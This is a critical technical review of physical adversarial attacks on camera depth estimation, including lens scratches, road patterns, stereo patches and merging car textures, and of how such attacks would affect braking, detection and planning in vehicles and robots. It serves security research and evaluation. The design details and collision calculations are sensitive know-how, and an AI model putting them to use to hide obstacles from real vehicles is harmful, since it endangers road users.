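The attack in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (June 2026) uses a small scratch on the camera lens or its protective cover and doesn't alter the scene. The scratch scatters light from a bright point, such as a headlight or the sun's reflection on a car, and produces a streak in the image. If the streak falls near a vehicle, it disturbs the edges and contrasts that the network uses to estimate distance. The image looks normal when there is no bright source in the right place.

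The attacker chooses the position and angle of the scratch in advance, using approximate data about the camera and the outputs of a similar network. The loss is the mean depth in a box around the target vehicle, which the attacker raises or lowers, and includes no term for the background.

One test added simulated streaks to 33 recorded driving scenes. The strongest attacks, both at night, reduced the vehicle distances predicted by the md4all network by 32 per cent and increased those predicted by DCPI-Depth by 36 per cent. A 36 per cent increase would put the example car at 13.6 m, but its mean depth would have to triple for it to blend into the flat road.

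The physical tests used a white SUV and two cameras mounted one above the other, one with a scratched cover and one with a clean cover for comparison. As the SUV drove towards the cameras, the effect was strongest when it was about 15 to 30 m away. The largest shift away from the camera occurred by day on md4all, where a vehicle at 20 m appeared to be at about 26 m. At night, with the SUV's lights off, the same scratched cover changed md4all's average depth estimate by only 0.1 per cent.

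In tests at fixed angles, the attack's effect depended on the direction of the light. By day, a 3D object detector clearly misjudged the vehicle's distance when the main light came from 15° or 45° off the camera's axis, but was little affected at other angles. At night the main effect was at 15°, where the estimated distance shifted by 17 per cent. With headlights pointing straight at the camera, the detector lost the vehicle in every frame, compared with 6 per cent of frames with the clean cover. This happened because glare saturated the image, and under high beams the detector also lost the vehicle with the clean camera. The detection failure is therefore not evidence that the vehicle took on the depth of its background.

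Other conditions weaken the attack. A scratch works only for vehicles at roughly the distance and angle it was designed for. In scenes not used for its design, it kept between 24 and 92 per cent of its effect. If there are too many lights, their streaks can cover the intended one. Errors in placing the scratch can remove most of the shift in predicted distance. The researchers have not tested cameras behind a windscreen. In the tests of transfer between networks, DCPI-Depth placed vehicles farther away and md4all mostly placed them nearer, largely regardless of the direction the scratch was designed for. An attacker without access to the target network may therefore be able to cause an error but not choose its direction.

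### What each attacker has to reach

| Attack | Physical access | Knowledge needed | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D2Fool | The object's whole surface | The network's parameters | 1:24 model cars |
| AdvRM | The road in front of the obstacle | The network's parameters | 1:50 printed road and model car |
| π-Jack | The roadside | Depth maps from the network or a similar one, camera parameters | Real scenes on closed roads |
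| Projected light | A clear line from projector to object | Depth maps from the network | 1:12 model room |
| Scratched lens | The camera, once | Outputs of a similar network, approximate camera data | Real SUV driving towards the cameras |

Ease of access doesn't by itself make an attack more dangerous. π-Jack works from the roadside, which anyone can reach, but the attacker can't control the direction of the error. A lens scratch requires access to a particular vehicle and affects only that vehicle, while a pattern on the road could affect every passing car that uses a vulnerable network. The projector has to stay in place and switched on throughout the attack.

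The need for white-box access is the main obstacle for 3D2Fool and AdvRM. Zheng, Lin and colleagues left black-box attacks to future work, and *Breaking Monocular Depth Estimation with DepthHack* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2025) later presented a black-box physical attack in three dimensions. An attacker might also extract the network from a vehicle of the same model, as Liu and colleagues assume, but their experiments used published networks and did not test this step.

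### A matching background or only a wrong distance

Of these five attacks, only the projected light aimed to match the depth of the empty scene, and only that study measured how far the prediction remained from it. It came closest to hiding a whole object with a sofa, hiding all but an armrest. For 3D2Fool, the only evidence that whole vehicles disappeared is selected depth maps, and the reported numbers measure only how far the predicted depth moved from the clean prediction.

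AdvRM changed the predicted distance of nearly all of an obstacle's pixels. This is a stronger effect than a partial disappearance, but a different one, because the obstacle stays in the depth map as a separate shape at the wrong distance. The scratched lens produced smaller shifts of the same kind, and π-Jack produced errors in both directions, with one tree merging into another. The two studies with real scenes and full-sized objects, π-Jack and the scratched lens, show wrong distances, while the closest measured match to a background comes from a locker in a model room.

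## Two-camera systems: hiding an object from stereo matching

A second camera removes the ambiguity that attacks on single images exploit. A model car 1 m away and a real car 10 m away can look identical to one camera, but the model car shifts ten times as far between the images from two cameras. The system can use this shift instead of inferring distance from shadows or position in the frame.

Depth equals focal length × baseline ÷ disparity. With the example cameras' focal length of 720 pixels and baseline of 0.5 m, an object at 10 m has a disparity of 36 pixels, and a background at 30 m has a disparity of 12 pixels. To blend the object into that background, the attacker must cause matching errors that reduce the measured disparity by 24 pixels across the object. An error of the same size in the other direction would put the object at 6 m.

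*Stereopagnosia* (Wong, Mundhra and Soatto, 2020) lists the conditions under which geometry alone determines how a point in one image matches a point in the other. Both cameras must see the point, it must look the same from both positions, and the texture around it must be distinctive. A plain white wall fails the last condition because any piece of it matches any other. Stereo networks estimate depth in such areas using what they learned in training. An attacker can therefore try to create false matches or to disrupt these learned estimates.

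### False matches from repeated texture

For a pixel at position x in the left image, the system compares candidates at x − d on the same row of the right image and picks the disparity d with the lowest matching cost C(x, d). If the texture repeats every s pixels, Xing and colleagues note, many candidates fit about equally well:

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for any whole number n

Suppose the object at 10 m has stripes that repeat every 24 pixels. Its true disparity is 36 pixels, but the stripes also line up at 12 and 60 pixels, which correspond to 30 m and 6 m. The stripes alone can't show which match is right, so the predicted depth depends on the surroundings and on how the network chooses among the matches.

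By itself, this ambiguity can hide only part of an object. In the right image, the false match, at a disparity of 12 pixels, lies 24 pixels to the right of the true one. For most of the object, the false match falls on another part of the object, which the attacker can paint, but for a strip 24 pixels wide along the right edge, it falls on the background, which the attacker can't paint. The strip takes up almost a fifth of the width of the example car's rear, and it would cover the whole of a post narrower than 33 cm. To hide the whole object, the network would have to fill in the strip from its surroundings.

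Blending into a flat road is also difficult because stripes with one spacing give the same error in every row, while the example car needs an error of zero at the tyres, 18 pixels halfway up and 36 at the roof.

False matches also occur without an attacker. RealSense says its D400 depth cameras get depth mainly by solving this matching problem. In *Wrong depth value D410*, a customer named Lars reported that the camera returned a wrong distance for a floor with a repeating pattern, while similar floors had usually produced areas with no distance. *Mitigation of Repetitive Pattern Effect of Intel® RealSense™ Depth Cameras D400 Series*, a guide by Zhao, Nie and colleagues, deals with such errors.

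### Faint changes to both images

The first attacks on stereo networks used patterns too faint to see. In *Stereopagnosia*, Wong and colleagues added one such pattern to the left image and a different one to the right. Their largest bound was about five of 255 brightness steps, the same as in the single-camera attack of 2020. The table shows the share of pixels with a wrong disparity, meaning one off by more than 3 pixels and more than 5 per cent.

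| Network | No attack | One gradient step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 1% | 42% | 87% |
| DeepPruner | 1% | 60% | 100% |
| PSMNet | 3% | 97% | 100% |

Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. PSMNet was the easiest to fool. Wong and colleagues think this is because it stacks the features from the two images and learns how to compare them, whereas AANet and DeepPruner compare them explicitly. The many-step perturbations made for the other two networks transferred poorly to AANet, causing errors in only 6 to 8 per cent of pixels.

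The attack had no target depth, and the shapes of cars and people often remained in the disparity map with the wrong values, so an error rate of 100 per cent does not mean that any object disappeared. Wong and colleagues explain that these objects have enough texture for unique matches, which preserves their shapes.

They also considered the attack infeasible in practice, because an attacker would rarely have full access to the network and computing the perturbations took about 29 seconds. A more basic obstacle is that separate perturbations give one physical point two different colours, while a matt surface has nearly the same colour from both cameras. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* makes this criticism of most earlier stereo attacks. Cheng, Wu and Healey, in *Revisiting Non-Parametric Matching Cost Volumes for Robust and Generalizable Stereo Matching*,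 instead designed perturbations that keep the colours consistent, to test whether stereo networks learn to match.

In *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations across Different Architectures and Datasets*, Berger, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) optimised a small square tile for each camera and repeated it across the whole image. The same pair of tiled patterns worked on many scenes, so they did not need to compute a new perturbation for each one. It raised the error rate to 48 per cent on AANet and 88 per cent on PSMNet. However, concealment usually requires making an object look farther away, and these perturbations mostly made scenes look nearer, increasing the most common disparity from about 2 pixels to about 50.

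Cars were also among the least affected objects. On AANet, 17 per cent of car pixels had a wrong disparity, compared with 73 per cent of sky pixels. Berger and colleagues suggest that uniform surfaces are affected most because they have little detail to match. This suggests that hiding a car with faint changes would be difficult, since nearly all of its pixels need a specific wrong disparity.

Other attacks also caused errors without hiding an object. *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks* (2024) describes another pixel-level attack, which made AANet, DeepPruner and CREStereo predict wrong disparities. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes how shining light into a drone's two cameras causes false matches, which make nonexistent obstacles appear in its depth estimates.

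### Gaps between the repetitions

In *DepthVanish*, Xing and colleagues moved the repeated texture from the whole image to a printable patch, but simple repetition failed. When such a patch was 7 m from the cameras in a KITTI scene, RAFT-Stereo, a network that refines its disparity map over several passes, estimated the patch's distance as 7.1 m.

Adding regular horizontal gaps between the repetitions raised the estimate only to 7.2 m, but vertical gaps raised it to 12.7 m and a grid of both raised it to 14.1 m. The grid also held up better when Xing and colleagues tilted the patch. The matching formula doesn't explain why gaps help, because texture with gaps repeats just as regularly as texture without them. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore the theory behind the weakness.

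Fixed gaps worked poorly close to the cameras, so DepthVanish optimises the gaps and the texture together. It optimises one small element and repeats it to form the patch. One term of the loss changes the predicted disparity, another pushes the element towards two sharply separated tones, and a third encourages smooth areas. The last two produce clear gaps within the element. In the ablation on RAFT-Stereo, either removing the two-tone term or giving the smoothness term too little weight weakened the attack considerably.

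The stated target is zero disparity, or infinite distance. The printed loss is different:

L = mean of (disparity with the patch − disparity without the patch)² over the patch area

The optimisation minimises this quantity. Without the patch, the background is visible there, so the formula would make the patch blend in. The score instead matches the stated target, counting a pixel as a success only if its disparity is clearly wrong and close enough to zero. The following results are for three of the five networks, with a patch of 0.89 by 1.26 m placed digitally 5 m from the cameras in 40 KITTI scenes.

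| Network | Berger and colleagues' pattern, used as a patch | Fixed gaps | DepthVanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 6% | 3% | 55% |
| DeepPruner | 8% | 55% | 97% |
| STTR | 5% | 5% | 92% |

STTR is a transformer, and the other two networks were AANet and RAFT-Stereo. The results were similar on a second set of street scenes in sun, fog, rain and cloud. Xing and colleagues count an object as having disappeared when the score is above 80 per cent, and the patch did not reach that threshold on PSMNet. They concede that the first comparison is unfair, because Berger and colleagues designed their pattern as a faint change to the whole image.

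Even on this score, a large disparity error did not always mean success. With fixed gaps, the mean error on STTR was 45 pixels, but only 5 per cent of the patch counted as far enough away. With DepthVanish, the mean error was 69 pixels on STTR and 66 on RAFT-Stereo. A patch at 5 m has a disparity of 72 pixels in the example camera, and slightly more in KITTI's, so little of the disparity remained. If the street behind the patch was far away, this result would fit both targets, and which one the attack reached can't be determined from the scores.

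For a physical test, Xing and colleagues mounted printed patches on a white board and photographed them with a phone from two positions 30 cm apart. The networks estimated that the patch area was far away, though the error was smaller than in the edited images. The researchers attribute the smaller error to changing light and imprecise phone positions. They used the board for contrast, so the test shows that the patch itself receives a false distance, not that it can hide the board.

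They then tried the patches on a commercial stereo camera, the RealSense D435i, without optimising them for it. Patches made for each of the five networks disrupted the camera's depth map, including when the researchers turned them. The attack needed no access to the camera's matching software. But the evidence consists of pictures, and it matters whether the camera assigns a region a large distance or none, because a robot might treat the first as free space and the second as unknown.

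### A texture that merges with the surroundings

When an attack falsifies the distance of only a flat patch, the rest of the object still appears in the depth map. Zhao, Huai and colleagues addressed this by covering the entire vehicle with a texture, as 3D2Fool had done for single cameras. They call their method a merging attack because it adjusts the predicted depths of different parts of the car, including its contour, to match the surroundings. They first released the work in November 2025, and it appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026.

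Training starts with a pair of KITTI images that contains a car. A 3D object detector estimates the car's position, size and heading. The program then replaces the car with a 3D model that carries the texture, and renders the model once from each camera's position. Every point of the texture therefore appears where the cameras would record it on a real car.

Zhao and colleagues criticise earlier patch attacks for pasting the same pattern into both images with a simple sideways shift. Such a shift is correct for a flat patch that faces the cameras, but not for a whole car. If the rear of the example car is 10 m away, it shifts by 36 pixels, while the front, 4.5 m farther away, shifts by 25.

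The target depth comes from the contour, as described earlier, with separate averages for the upper and lower parts of the car. To divide the car, the program averages the depth of the ring around it, finds the points on the left and right of the contour whose depths are closest to this average, and draws a line between them. During training, the program also varies the lighting and adds noise to imitate rain and fog.

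Zhao and colleagues tested the textures in the driving simulator CARLA, with the car 3 to 30 m away and facing in any direction. They measured how well the car merged with its surroundings using E_blend, the share of car pixels that still differ from the ring around the car by more than the threshold.

| Network | Untouched car | Best earlier attack | Merging attack | Car pixels changed by the merging attack |
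|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 63% | 48% | 6% | 55% |
| GA-Net | 64% | 41% | 7% | 59% |
| RAFT-Stereo | 79% | 50% | 8% | 57% |
| CREStereo | 68% | 43% | 7% | 60% |
| AnyStereo | 57% | 47% | 6% | 58% |

The result hardly changed as the car's heading varied through the full circle. E_blend rose only from 6 per cent at the nearest distance to 8 per cent at the farthest, and it was 9 per cent in the worst weather. The two earlier attacks were at a disadvantage because they were flat patches, which the researchers applied to the surface of the 3D car.

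A texture optimised for PSMNet also worked on GA-Net, where E_blend was 9 per cent, and on RAFT-Stereo, where it was 13 per cent. It transferred much better than the faint perturbations did. A texture made for RAFT-Stereo achieved 8 per cent on that network.

The ablation is the most informative part of the paper. It separates the effect of correct stereo geometry from that of the merging target:

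| Training method | Pixels that stand out (E_blend) | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hiding loss, same viewpoint for both cameras | 69% | 2% |
| Merging loss, same viewpoint for both cameras | 67% | 2% |
| Ordinary hiding loss, correct viewpoints | 41% | 52% |
| Merging loss, correct viewpoints | 6% | 57% |

The texture had almost no effect without the correct viewpoints. With them, both losses changed about half of the car's pixels, but only the merging loss brought most of the car close to its surroundings. The ordinary loss, taken from 3D2Fool, pushes the car away and leaves its contour visible. None of the single-camera patch studies includes as direct a test of whether a blending target improves blending.

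### How much the merging score proves

The unit of the threshold of 20 remains unclear, but other formulas in the paper offer a clue. Zhao and colleagues also describe an "appearing" attack, which makes a car look nearer by pushing its value towards a maximum. A larger value therefore means a nearer object, as in disparity, even though the paper calls the value depth.

If the threshold is 20 pixels of disparity, an untouched object at 10 m counts as visible against a background at 30 m, because their disparities differ by 24 pixels. Against a wall at 20 m, the difference is only 18 pixels, so the object counts as merged. With the example camera, no object beyond 18 m could count as visible against any background. Yet in the physical test, 40 per cent of an untouched car's pixels stood out at 24 m, so the paper may have rescaled the disparities or used different camera geometry.

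The two scores also conflict. On RAFT-Stereo, the share of pixels that stood out fell from 79 to 8 per cent. If the ring's depth stayed the same, at least 70 per cent of the car's pixels must have changed, but the paper reports 57 per cent. The attack may also have altered the ring's depth, which would be a disturbance outside the car, or the count of changed pixels may ignore small changes. The printed formula counts any change, but a random texture scored only 2 to 5 per cent, which suggests that the program used some tolerance.

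An object with a low E_blend can still have a visible outline. On the rear of the example car, 6 per cent of the pixels would be enough to form a rim about two pixels wide. The published depth maps show cars without clear boundaries, but the paper doesn't separately measure the jump in depth at the contour.

For the physical test, the researchers printed a 1:30 model car, applied the texture and took 300 stereo pairs with two phones. E_blend was between 7 and 10 per cent across different times of day, viewing angles and distances, compared with 40 to 56 per cent for the untouched model. The reported distances of 12 and 24 m presumably refer to a full-sized car, which would put the model 40 and 80 cm from the phones. At that scale, a half-metre baseline would be 1.7 cm, much less than the width of a phone, so the test may have used a baseline that was wider for its scale than that of a car's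 cameras.

### Blending with one camera and with two

The merging attack has broader measurements of blending than any of the single-camera attacks, covering five networks and all headings. Among the single-camera attacks, the shape-varying patches have a target error in an unclear unit, and the projected light left 31 per cent of the original gap on one model locker. These results can't be ranked directly because the merging attack's score, E_blend, counts pixels beyond a threshold, while the other two measure the size of the remaining error. Zhao and colleagues also compared the car with a ring around it, not with the same scene without the car.

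The evidence shows that a second camera is not enough to prevent concealment. The ablation shows that the geometric constraint makes the attacker's task harder, but a texture that respects it can still mislead the network. A second camera does seem to prevent attackers from easily reusing attacks made for a single camera. In CARLA, Zhao and colleagues show a car that remains visible to a stereo network despite its 3D2Fool texture.

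The physical evidence is weaker for both kinds of system. DepthVanish worked on a commercial stereo camera, but only with a flat patch and without error measurements. The merging attack matched a car to its surroundings only in simulation and on a small model. Neither of the two 2025 attacks was tested on the newer stereo networks FoundationStereo and PromptStereo. *PromptStereo* (2026) compares these networks on ordinary scenes and on difficult surfaces such as mirrors.

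## What a hidden obstacle does to a vehicle or robot

Software in the vehicle or robot turns the depth map into a list of obstacles, a map of free space or a braking command. That software may miss an object that still shows in the depth map, or react to one that has almost vanished from it. How closely an object's predicted distance must match the background to hide it therefore depends on how the software uses the map.

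### Four uses of a depth map

The simplest use is a rule that brakes when something is nearer than a set distance. The road in front of the bumper is always near, so the rule has to ignore it, for example by computing each point's height above the ground. For the example camera on a flat road,

height = 1.5 m − pixels below the horizon × depth ÷ 720

A perfectly blended car has a height of zero at every pixel, so the rule discards it along with the road. Displacement only delays the rule's response. Liu and colleagues' road pattern increased predicted distances by a factor of 2.5 on average, and at that factor a rule set to 30 m would not respond until the car was 12 m away. If a rim of the car is still predicted at its true distance, it would trigger the rule, unless the program ignores small groups of pixels to avoid false alarms.

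Displacement is less useful against a program that looks for depth jumps, because there is still a jump at the car's outline. The program would miss the car only if it searched for regions nearer than their surroundings and discarded the apparent hole in the road as an error. Blending the car into the background removes the jump, unless a rim is left around the car.

Many 3D object detectors take a lidar point cloud as input. To use one with a camera, software projects each pixel of the depth map into space, producing a point cloud called pseudo-LiDAR. A point's sideways position is its distance in pixels from the image centre, multiplied by depth and divided by the focal length, so an error in depth also changes the object's size. If the network doubles the example car's distance to 20 m, the car becomes 3.6 m wide and 3 m tall, with its lower half below the road. A detector that has learned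 what cars look like may not recognise this shape, so displacement can make it miss the car altogether, even though all the car's points are still in the cloud. A leftover rim may not be enough for a detection either, but none of the studies tested this.

Planners often use an occupancy map, which divides the surroundings into cells and marks each as free, occupied or unknown. The mapping program follows the line of sight from the camera through each pixel, marks the cells before the predicted depth as free, and marks the cell at that depth as occupied if the point is above the road. When the attack displaces a car or blends it into the background, the program marks the cells where the car stands as free. Blending also makes the program mark road behind the car as free, although the camera has never seen that area. If a rim of the car remains in the depth prediction, it would appear on the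 map as two thin posts 1.8 m apart. A vehicle 1.8 m wide would not fit between them, so the planner would still go round, provided the map keeps objects about 4 cm wide.

| Use of the depth map | Displacement | Blending | Leftover outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking below a set distance | Delays the response | Loses the obstacle | Usually still triggers braking |
| Search for depth jumps | Usually leaves the obstacle visible | Loses the obstacle | Leaves the obstacle visible |
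| 3D detection on pseudo-LiDAR | Often loses the obstacle or misplaces it | Loses the obstacle | Uncertain |
| Occupancy map | Frees the cells where the obstacle stands | Frees those cells and the road behind | Still blocks the way if the map keeps thin objects |

The table follows from geometry. The only one of these uses with detailed measurements under attack is pseudo-LiDAR.

### A patched car in a point cloud

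Cheng and colleagues fed attacked depth maps to PointPillars, a network that detects objects in point clouds. They had trained it from scratch on pseudo-LiDAR from Monodepth2, because real lidar points have a different density. The test used 100 KITTI street scenes with a car pasted in 7 m from the camera. PointPillars found the unpatched car in every scene. When an optimised patch covered a ninth of the car's rear, the network missed the car in 95 per cent of scenes with depth from Monodepth2, 93 per cent with Depthhints and 98 per cent with Manydepth. When the patch covered a third of the rear, PointPillars missed the car every time.

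The paper's summary reports a mean depth error above 6 m and an attack success rate of 93 per cent. Each is the lowest value among the three networks, but they come from different networks. Manydepth had the lowest error, 6.3 m, but the highest success rate. Monodepth2's error was nearly three times as large, yet the detector, PointPillars, missed the car slightly less often. An average error of 6.3 m almost doubles the apparent distance of a car 7 m away, which may already distort its shape too much for PointPillars to detect it. PointPillars was also trained on Monodepth2's point clouds, so it may have been less accurate on Manydepth's.

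For the road test, the researchers put a printed patch on a 2016 BMW X1 and followed the car at 7 to 10 m, filming with an iPhone 11. They drove three routes, once without the patch and once with it. The routes included turns, shadows and different directions of sunlight. Monodepth2 then estimated depth for five frames from each second of video.

| Route | Car detected without the patch | Car detected with the patch | Mean depth error with the patch |
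|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.32% of 477 frames | 9.62% of 468 frames | 6.73 m |
| 2 | 85.92% of 412 frames | 2.70% of 408 frames | 8.92 m |
| 3 | 86.57% of 402 frames | 2.49% of 402 frames | 7.68 m |
| All | 90.70% of 1,291 frames | 5.16% of 1,278 frames | 7.77 m |

This is strong evidence that a printed patch can defeat a pseudo-LiDAR detector on a real road, but weaker evidence about collisions. The researchers analysed recorded video, so the detector's failures did not affect the driving. They tested one target car, one depth network and one detector, and did no comparison drive with an ordinary sticker of the same size. The perception system had no lidar, radar or ultrasonic sensors, and the researchers do not mention tracking the target car from frame to frame.

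The 7 m distance in the digital test is also short. Cheng and colleagues chose it as the braking distance at 25 mph (40 km/h), but to stop within it, a car would have to brake at about 9 m/s² with no reaction time.

### Stopping from 50 km/h

Suppose a vehicle drives at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, towards a stationary car. The vehicle's system takes 0.5 s to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s².

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 6.9 m + 13.8 m ≈ 21 m

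If the system detects the car at 30 m, the vehicle stops with 9 m to spare. If the car appears in the depth map only at 15 m, the vehicle has 8 m left when it starts to brake and hits the car at about 32 km/h. If the vehicle were travelling at 30 km/h, it would need only 9 m to stop, so it would avoid the car even with detection at 15 m.

At this speed, first detecting a stationary car at 7 m makes little difference, because the vehicle covers nearly all of that distance before it brakes and hits the car at almost 50 km/h. To cause a collision, the attack has to work earlier, while the vehicle travels from 30 m to 21 m away from the car. In a digital test, the patch designed by Cheng and colleagues caused a mean depth error of at least 3 m at all distances from 7 to 35 m, with the largest errors close to the camera. But at 30 m, a 3 m error is only a tenth of the distance, and they report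 no detection rates for the longer distances.

In the same example, a rule that brakes at a predicted distance of 30 m has a margin of 9 m, so the network would have to overestimate the distance by about 45 per cent before the vehicle hit the car. The road pattern multiplied the predicted distance by 2.5 on average, so the vehicle would respond at a true distance of 12 m and hit the car at about 40 km/h.

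Liu and colleagues argue that overestimating distance by 14 per cent is enough to cause a minor collision at 50 km/h. This is true only if the vehicle brakes at the last possible moment. Their stopping distance of 12 m also leaves no time for the system to respond, and they give 14 per cent of 12 m as 2.7 m, when it is 1.7 m.

### Why consecutive frames matter

The vehicle in the example takes about 1.1 s to travel from 30 m to 15 m. A camera that takes ten pictures a second records 11 frames in that time. If the vehicle brakes as soon as it detects the car in one frame, the attack has to succeed in all 11. Some systems wait for several detections in a row to avoid braking for noise, which makes the attack much easier. The table gives the chance that the vehicle has not started to respond by 15 m, assuming that success in each frame is independent of the others.

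| Share of frames in which the attack hides the car | System responds to one detection | System waits for three detections in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05% | 45% |
| 70% | 2% | 83% |
| 90% | 31% | 99% |
| 95% | 57% | over 99% |

An attack that works on nine images out of ten would thus fail more often than not against the first system and nearly always succeed against the second. But neighbouring frames look alike, so the attack's failures tend to come in runs, which helps the attacker against a system that responds to one detection.

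The road test by Cheng and colleagues produced 66 detections in 1,278 frames, or one every 3.9 s on average. Evenly spaced detections at that rate would leave ample time for a late response, but the paper doesn't report their spacing. On the first route, the average gap was only about 2 s. The same figures at 20 to 30 m would be much more useful for judging the risk of a collision with a stationary car.

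*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* optimises a fixed pattern of two scratches over a sequence of 3 to 20 frames of the same vehicle. A sequence is closer to a real approach than a single picture, but successive frames can be up to 2 s apart, and a car at 50 km/h travels 28 m in that time. The optimisation averages the predicted depth over the sequence, so a large shift in some frames can make up for failures in others. A braking system that responds to a single correct frame would not average them.

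Attacks on stop signs provide the clearest evidence that an attack's success rate on separate frames can be misleading. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed signs carrying published attack patterns from 45 m down to 4 m and measured how often ordinary image detectors found them. They then reproduced these detection rates in a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and vehicle controls. The attacks had average success rates of up to 71 per cent, yet the simulated car never ran a stop sign in ten runs for each case at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The tracker had always registered the sign before the car reached its braking distance.

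The 71 per cent figure also overstates the attack's effect. It is the average share of signs missed over nine distance ranges, and the detector could not find even a clean sign beyond 20 m. By the same calculation, it missed 66 per cent of clean signs. Most of an attack's score can therefore come from failures that would have occurred without it.

Wang and colleagues then designed an attack that accounted for the vehicle's braking and for how the sign's size in the image changes during the approach. It raised the violation rate by around 70 per cent, presumably in percentage points. The first result therefore shows that an attacker has to choose the right distances, but it doesn't prove that tracking makes a vehicle safe. The depth attacks would need the same kind of test.

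### Closed-loop driving

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's response changes what its sensors record next, so a late detection can affect the rest of the run. The strongest published result for blending comes from the stereo attack by Zhao and colleagues. They connected the attacked perception system to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and counted the runs in which the vehicle failed to avoid the textured car.

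| Stereo network | Car pixels that stand out under the merging attack | Collisions with the merging attack | Collisions with the more effective earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyStereo | 5.6% | 76% | 15% |
| PSMNet | 5.8% | 74% | 13% |
| GA-Net | 6.9% | 69% | 12% |
| CREStereo | 7.1% | 70% | 17% |
| RAFT-Stereo | 8.2% | 62% | 7% |

There were no collisions with an untouched car or a random texture. With one small exception, networks with fewer visible pixels had more collisions. This fits the idea that closer blending is more dangerous, but five networks are too few to establish it. The paper also gives no collision rate for the texture that had the correct stereo geometry but only made the car seem farther away, so it doesn't show whether blending causes more collisions than displacement.

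Zhao and colleagues don't state the number of runs. In the scenes they describe, the vehicle changed lane safely at a distance of 10 m when the car was untouched, but kept its speed and lane when the car carried the texture. They combined several perception outputs before passing them to the planner, but don't say which sensors contributed. It is also unclear whether the stereo network processed each new camera view as the vehicle moved. The result is important evidence that a false depth map can mislead a planner, but the rates don't predict how often a real vehicle would crash.

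Zhou et al. (2024), in *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, placed an additional lens in front of a camera to change the apparent size of objects. In their closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator, the vehicle normally stopped behind a fire truck but crashed into it under attack. However, they edited the simulator's correct depth map directly, without using a depth network. The test therefore shows how a false distance affects the planner, but assumes that the lens can produce that distance. In physical tests with a concave lens, a car 12 m away appeared at most 16.7 m away on a phone camera and 13.1 m away on the test vehicle's camera. Even with the phone camera's larger error, a rule set to respond at a predicted distance of 30 m would respond at a true distance of about 21.5 m, just in time to stop from 50 km/h.

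Two studies from 2026 add closed-loop tests of related attacks. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, vehicles share lidar data, and the attacker falsifies the position of a stopped car that slightly blocks the lane. Shifting its reported position sideways out of the lane delayed braking in four of ten simulated cases. In the worst case, the approaching vehicle was still moving at 22 km/h 0.1 s before impact, about 60 cm from the car. The car stayed in the shared data throughout, so the attack could be dangerous without making it disappear. But because the attack changed lidar data, the four-in-ten result can't serve as an estimate for attacks on camera depth.

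*AD²* (2026) tests existing attacks on driving systems that turn camera images into driving decisions. It uses the CARLA simulator and scores each run by the share of the route completed, with a deduction for every collision or traffic violation. The researchers left tests with a real vehicle to later work because of the cost. Cost may also explain why the studies of depth attacks use only simulators, scale models and recorded video.

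### What other sensors and software would still see

A printed pattern may change how strongly a car reflects a lidar's laser pulses, but not how long they take to return, so the lidar still measures the car's true distance. Radar also measures distance directly, along with relative speed, and a car's metal body reflects it well. But software often filters out stationary objects, because bridges and signs reflect radar too, so radar helps least when the car is stopped. Ultrasonic sensors reach only a few metres, which is enough for parking but not for stopping from 50 km/h.

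A separate image detector could still draw a box around the car, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They add that the box has no distance, so the vehicle could still misjudge how close the car is. This is true of the detector's output, but other software can estimate distance from the box. If the car's true height is known,

distance = focal length × true height ÷ height in the image

Cheng and colleagues used this formula to calculate the true distance in their road test. The example car is 36 pixels tall at 30 m and 72 pixels tall at 15 m, so its box doubles in height within 1.1 s. Even without the car's true height, software that tracks the box could detect from this growth that a collision is near. Some attacks may also disable the image detector. In experiments by Zhou et al., the blur from strong lenses made an ordinary detector stop detecting the car.

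Tracking over time helps only if the system detected the car before the attack took effect. The tracker then predicts where the car should be and can keep tracking it for a while without new detections. An occupancy map that combines frames also retains earlier readings, but if free and occupied readings count equally, an object that shows in fewer than half of the frames will eventually disappear from the map.

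The attack papers show that vehicles have used camera depth, but give little evidence of how much cars on the road in 2026 rely on it when deciding whether to brake. Cheng and colleagues cite Tesla's Autopilot and Baidu's Apollo Lite as production systems that estimate depth from cameras. Zhou et al. chose a Tesla Model 3 for their simulation because it senses its surroundings only with cameras. Zhao and colleagues report that driving systems increasingly use stereo matching, but support this with the home pages of Baidu, Waymo and Mobileye. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 news report in which a hacker showed depth predictions from a Tesla.

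No study discussed here demonstrates a concealment attack on the depth estimation of a deployed vehicle while it was driving itself, and none links a real accident to such an attack.

### Drones and indoor robots

A small drone may have fewer alternatives to its camera, because every additional sensor adds weight and uses power. In *Monocular Obstacle Avoidance Based on Inverse PPO for Fixed-wing UAVs*, Chai, Su and colleagues (2024) developed a system that estimates depth from a single image and passes it to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. They tested it in simulation, including with real flight hardware in the loop, but did not attack it.

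A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so it has to turn to avoid an obstacle. At 15 m/s in a 45-degree bank, its turning radius is about 23 m. To pass 2 m to the side of a pole, it has to start turning about 9 m before the pole, and a 0.5 s delay adds 7.5 m. Hiding an obstacle may also be easier than on a road, because an obstacle with only sky behind it blends in when its predicted depth is the maximum. This suggests a plausible risk for drones with one camera, but none of the studies tests it in flight.

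Indoor robots move more slowly than cars. A robot travelling at 0.5 m/s that takes 0.5 s to respond and brakes at 1 m/s² stops within 38 cm. It takes about 1.2 s to move from 1 m to 38 cm from an obstacle, so at ten frames a second the attack would still have to hide the obstacle in about 12 consecutive frames. The slower speed mainly reduces the damage in a collision. A 50 kg robot at 0.5 m/s has about 6 joules of kinetic energy, while a 1.5-tonne car at 32 km/h has about 60,000.

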